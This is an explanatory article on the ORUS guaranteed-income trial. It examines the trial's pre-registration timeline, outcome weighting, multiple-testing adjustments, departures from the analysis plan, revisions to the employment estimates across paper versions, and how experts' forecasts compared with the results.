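The federal Administration for Children and Families runs the Pathways to Work clearinghouse, which rates how confidently a study's findings can be attributed to the program it tested. The clearinghouse gave its top rating, "High", to ORUS's design and to every ORUS finding it lists, probably because of the study's random assignment and low attrition.

At 30 months, ACF lists a 2.9-point fall in employment based on the surveys and a 7.0-point fall based on the wage records. It rates both estimates "High", so the ratings do not show which one is right.

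ORUS compares well with other US trials of guaranteed income. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) identified 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 were randomized trials with published effects on employment, and half of those had 151 or fewer people in the treatment group. Average attrition was 37% in the 26 trials for which they could calculate it.

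The table compares the four largest trials.

| Trial | Treatment group | Control group | Total paid to each recipient | Effect on employment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORUS | 1,000 | 2,000 | $36,000 | −4.1 |
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | 4,992 | $12,000 | −4 |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 730 | $2,700 | +0.2 |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | 1,402 | $12,000 | −5 |

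The ORUS figure differs slightly from the 3.9 points in the 2025 revision. BIG:LEAP had three times as many recipients as ORUS but relied on surveys alone and lost 55% of its original sample. With losses that large, differences in who dropped out could easily produce or hide a 4-point effect.

Small trials have a different problem: they can reliably detect only large effects. The median group sizes in the review are 151 people for treatment and 175 for control. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on employment only if the effect is about 16 percentage points or more, even if everyone answers. The same calculation for ORUS gives about 5 points. This helps to explain why the estimates from all 30 trials range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, while those from the four largest trials are close together.

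Corinth and Mayhew credit ORUS with "little to no attrition", partly because it used administrative data. That is fair for the surveys but a little generous for the wage records. More than a third of participants never appeared in those records, although nobody could drop out of them.

### After the payments

The researchers have published little about what happened after the payments stopped in October 2023. Vivalt and colleagues include wage records from shortly afterward. The treatment group still appeared to work and earn less than the control group, but the difference was smaller than during the program and no longer statistically significant. OpenResearch said in its summary of the employment results that it would analyze what happens after the transfers end.

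The researchers asked participants to share their records for 30 years, and can follow the earnings and education of those who agreed until about 2050 without having to find or survey them again. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that later work could examine whether the effects on employment last and how participants' children fare as they grow up. The Illinois and Texas wage records will become less complete as more participants move to other states.

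## What the researchers committed to in advance

ORUS has hundreds of outcomes, enough for some striking results to turn up by chance. If the payments had changed nothing and the researchers tested 100 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they would expect about five false positives and have a 99% chance of at least one. By reporting only those, they could make ineffective payments look helpful or harmful without falsifying anything. They could also search through subgroups, years and definitions until they found a significant result.

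Pre-registration makes this kind of selection visible. Before analyzing the results, researchers post a pre-analysis plan, a dated public document that commits them to specific outcomes and statistical methods. Readers can then check the published paper against the plan.

### The registry record

ORUS is registered as AEARCTR-0006750 in the American Economic Association's public registry of randomized trials. Bartik's registration lists November 18, 2020 as the start of the $1,000 payments. The day before, the researchers uploaded ten plans, covering employment, time use, health, children, household finances, material hardship, housing and mobility, relations within the household, psychological and social measures, and political attitudes. They had already collected baseline answers by then, but nobody had received $1,000 yet.

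They then revised the plans three times.

| Uploaded | Plans | Label | Interviews finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2020 | 10 | None | Baseline |
| August 31, 2022 | 9 | "Pre midline" | All of the midline |
| August 11 and 14, 2023 | 11 | "Pre endline" | Nearly all of the endline |
| November 13, 2023 | 3 | "Pre additional administrative measures" | All |

The 2022 set has no new plan for household finances. The 2023 set adds the first separate plan for criminal justice. The last three cover employment, health and time use.

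The researchers uploaded the August 2023 plans twice. The August 11 version of Bartik's registration lists a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. All eleven checksums differ from the ones posted three days later, but readers can't tell from them how much the researchers rewrote.

### How firm the commitment was

Despite its label, the "pre midline" upload came four weeks after the midline interviews ended. The final "pre endline" upload came only one day before the endline interviews ended.

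Vivalt and colleagues list their changes to the plan in Appendix F of the employment paper. They write that they made the first set before receiving the midline data, and the next set after receiving it but before receiving the endline data. University of Michigan staff conducted the interviews, so the researchers may well not have had the answers until some weeks after the last interview. Readers have to trust the researchers' account of the timing, because the registry records when a plan was submitted but not when the researchers received the data.

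By their own account, the researchers already had the midline answers when they revised the plans in August 2023. They had also been receiving web survey answers every month since the payments began. They had examined these enough to judge that response rates differed little between the two groups, and they cite this as a reason for one of their choices. They do not say in the appendix whether they had also compared the groups' answers.

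The 2020 plans are therefore the strongest commitment, since no results existed when the researchers posted them. The copy of the financial plan that Vivalt and colleagues posted online cites research from 2023 and describes events from after the payments began, so it is not one of the 2020 plans and probably dates from August 2023. It is good evidence of what the researchers intended before they had the endline data, but not of what they intended in 2020.

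Most of the changes in Appendix F are small. For example, before receiving the midline data, the researchers added questions about canceled shifts and how hard it was to take time off. At that stage they also made a more important change, to how they would correct for testing many outcomes. They had planned to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of getting even one false positive, but switched to a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among statistically significant results.

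### Items, components and families

Grouping related outcomes reduces the number of main tests. In the financial plan, Vivalt and colleagues give the example of moving more than three times in a year, which is an item in the component "excessive residential mobility". That component belongs to the family "housing hardship".

The researchers estimate the effect on each item with the equation

outcome = α + β × treated + γ × controls + error,

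where "treated" is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and β is the effect of the larger payment. They choose the controls with Lasso, a method that starts from a long list of baseline characteristics and keeps only those that help predict the outcome. Leaving the choice to an algorithm prevents researchers from trying different controls until they get a result they like.

Next, the researchers divide each estimate by the outcome's standard deviation in the control group, so that results in dollars, hours and five-point scales share the same unit. The effect on a component is the average across its items, and the effect on a family is the average across its components. They estimate all the items jointly because one person's answers tend to be related and so are not independent evidence.

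Averaging the components equally gives some items far more influence than others. The job quality family has 35 items in six components. Hourly pay is its own component, so it makes up a sixth of the result. Another component, quality of work life, has 19 items, from boredom to discrimination, each making up less than 1%. A large improvement in how supervisors treat people would therefore barely change the overall index, although Vivalt and colleagues also publish the result for every item.

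### Why later years count for more

The researchers measured many outcomes several times and combined the answers into one number per person. They gave the long interviews 70% of the weight and the web surveys 30%. Within the interviews, the endline got 70% and the midline 30%. Within the web surveys, the third year got 50%, the second 30% and the first 20%. For an item that appeared in every survey, the weights are:

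| Source | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Endline interview | 70% × 70% | 49% |
| Midline interview | 70% × 30% | 21% |
| Web surveys, year 3 | 30% × 50% | 15% |
| Web surveys, year 2 | 30% × 30% | 9% |
| Web surveys, year 1 | 30% × 20% | 6% |

The third year thus gets 64% of the weight and the first year 6%. Vivalt and colleagues gave later years more weight because some effects may take time to build up, the length of the payments was one of the study's unusual features, and the pandemic made the first year less typical. They favored the interviews because they expected better answers and less bias from nonresponse.

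The weights make a short-lived benefit hard to detect in the pooled estimate. If the payments raised an outcome by 0.10 standard deviations in the first year and had no effect later, the pooled effect would be only 0.006. Well-being followed a similar pattern. The treatment group reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference shrank in the second and was slightly negative, though not significant, by the end. The pooled effect was not significant.

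That reasonably answers whether the payments made people lastingly happier. It is a poor measure of how much happiness they produced over the three years, for which each year should count equally. The weights have the opposite effect on the employment results, because the fall in work grew over time. In the surveys, the fall in employment was 2.9 percentage points at endline but 2.2 points in the pooled estimate. The researchers list no later change to the weights in Appendix F, so they presumably chose them in 2020, before they could know how the weights would affect the results.

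### Adjusting for many tests

To control the false discovery rate, the researchers convert each p-value into a q-value using a method by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply each by the number of tests, and divide by its rank. If a result then has a higher q-value than one with a larger p-value, it takes the lower q-value.

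| p-value | Calculation | q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 3 / 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 × 3 / 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 × 3 / 3 | 0.20 |

The middle result is significant at the 5% level before the adjustment but not after it.

If hundreds of tests were adjusted together, even a real effect on a main outcome could fail to reach significance. The researchers therefore put the tests in tiers. Families are in the top tier, followed by components, primary items, and exploratory results such as subgroups and single years. Tests they thought of after filing the plans are at the bottom. The researchers adjust each result only for tests in its own tier and the tiers above.

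Suppose the three results in the table are main outcomes, and the researchers add seven exploratory tests. One has a p-value of 0.02 and the other six are above 0.20. The main results keep their q-values. The researchers adjust the exploratory result of 0.02 for all ten tests, and it has the second-lowest p-value, so its q-value is 0.02 × 10 / 2, or 0.10. This stricter adjustment is a second obstacle to detecting a benefit confined to the first year, because the single-year estimate that would show it is exploratory.

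The financial plan is ambiguous on this point. Vivalt and colleagues first write that they will adjust a primary item for tests in the same family, then give an example in which they adjust it for every primary item in the paper. In the employment paper they adjust within families, which is usually more lenient.

The employment paper draws on five of the plans, including those on finances, time use and psychological measures. The researchers had committed to adjusting each outcome for multiple testing together with the others in its original plan, so they could not make a result look stronger by moving it into a paper with fewer tests.

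### Departures from the plan

The most notable change in Appendix F concerns the employment result. The labor supply family originally combined whether a person had a job and how many hours they worked. The researchers later made having a job the family's main result and moved hours to a lower tier, on the grounds that this was easier to interpret. This late change gave the employment figure a milder adjustment, but it probably did not matter much, since the estimates for employment and hours are both about 2.3 standard errors from zero.

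The researchers also changed how they measured spending. They had planned to rely mainly on the long interviews, but more people answered the web surveys than expected, so they combined the two sources. Some of their subgroup comparisons were also unplanned. They found larger reductions in work in Texas than in Illinois, and larger losses of income among people without children at home. They put both comparisons in the lowest tier.

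The appendix leaves out two departures from the financial plan. One concerns people who skipped a survey round. In the plan, Vivalt and colleagues fill the gap with the average for the person's group. In the employment paper, they shift the missing round's weight to the rounds the person did answer. For example, someone might have had a job at endline but missed the midline, when 70% of their group was employed. Using only the interviews, that person scores 0.91 under the plan (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7) and 1 in the paper. In Appendix F, the researchers write only that they "further specified" the treatment of missing observations. The employment plan may have had its own rule. Few people missed an interview, so the choice can hardly affect the interview results.

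The researchers also omitted a planned estimate that would have used the administrative-data comparison group as extra controls. They disclosed this in a footnote to the financial plan, explaining that the gain in precision was small, that some applicants had had a very high or very low chance of ending up in that group, and that fewer people than expected had enrolled in the program.

### How the headline numbers changed

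The researchers have published three main versions of the employment paper. The income figures exclude the payments themselves.

| Version | Fall in yearly individual income | Fall in labor market participation | Income lost per extra dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $1,500 | 2.0 points | At least 12 cents |
| January 2025 | $2,000 | 3.9 points | 18 cents |
| September 2025 | $1,800 | 3.9 points | 16 cents |

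The jump in the January 2025 revision came from combining the surveys with employers' wage reports, which show a larger effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues do not mention these reports in the introduction to the original paper, and the numbers there are close to the survey estimates in the later versions.

The researchers had planned for part of this change. They had committed to preferring administrative data where they could get it, so they were not free to keep the smaller survey estimate as their main result. In the financial plan, however, they ranked federal tax records first and treated state wage reports as an alternative. They also had not explicitly planned to pool the wage reports with survey answers. Vivalt and colleagues describe the pooling as "in the spirit of" the original preference. It made the main estimate smaller than the wage reports alone would have.

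The $1,800 estimate combines a pooled fall in wages of $1,590 with $213 for changes in self-employment, gig work and other income, which the researchers measured in surveys. They report no standard error for the total. The pooled wage estimate has a q-value of 0.24, so it is not significant after the adjustment for multiple tests. The evidence that income fell is stronger than this suggests, because a single survey question about individual income shows a fall of $2,300 with a q-value of 0.008. The size of the fall is much less certain. Appendix F covers only changes from the plan, so it does not explain why the estimate dropped from $2,000 to $1,800 between versions.

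Other results also changed. The estimated increase in the average spell without a job due to the payments fell from 1.1 months in the first two versions to 0.8 in the latest. The researchers also removed a mathematical model of how people choose between work and spending, and added results on spending and well-being.

### What experts predicted

Results can seem obvious once they are known. To guard against this, the researchers asked experts to predict the effects at the end of the program. They emailed 795 researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading US economists. Of these, 136 completed the survey and 43 answered the employment questions. About 95 users of the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for forecasting research results, also took part.

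| Effect at the end of the program | Median NBER forecast | Median platform forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, percentage points | −0.5 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Weekly working hours | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Hourly wage | +$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Looking for work, percentage points | −2.8 | Not asked | +7.0 |
| Enrolled in college or similar, percentage points | +2.9 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| Yearly wages in employers' reports | −$700 | $0 | −$2,700 |

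Vivalt and colleagues call the NBER forecasts for employment and hours fairly accurate because they mostly fall within the margin of error. That is generous for employment, where the result was almost six times the median forecast. The experts correctly predicted that people would work somewhat less. Their clearest mistakes were to expect two hoped-for benefits, better pay and more education, that the study did not find. Individual forecasts also varied widely, and only about 5% of the experts invited (43 people) answered the employment questions.

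### Publication and data

The September 2025 version of the employment paper is an NBER working paper, a format that economists use to circulate research before peer review.

Bartik's registration lists no public data. That entry dates from July 2024 and may be outdated, since it also describes the payments as unfinished nine months after they ended. Outsiders would struggle to check the wage results even if the researchers released the survey answers. The Illinois and Texas wage records are in separate secure systems, and the Texas provider, citing privacy, did not let the researchers import even the variable that shows which participants knew each other.
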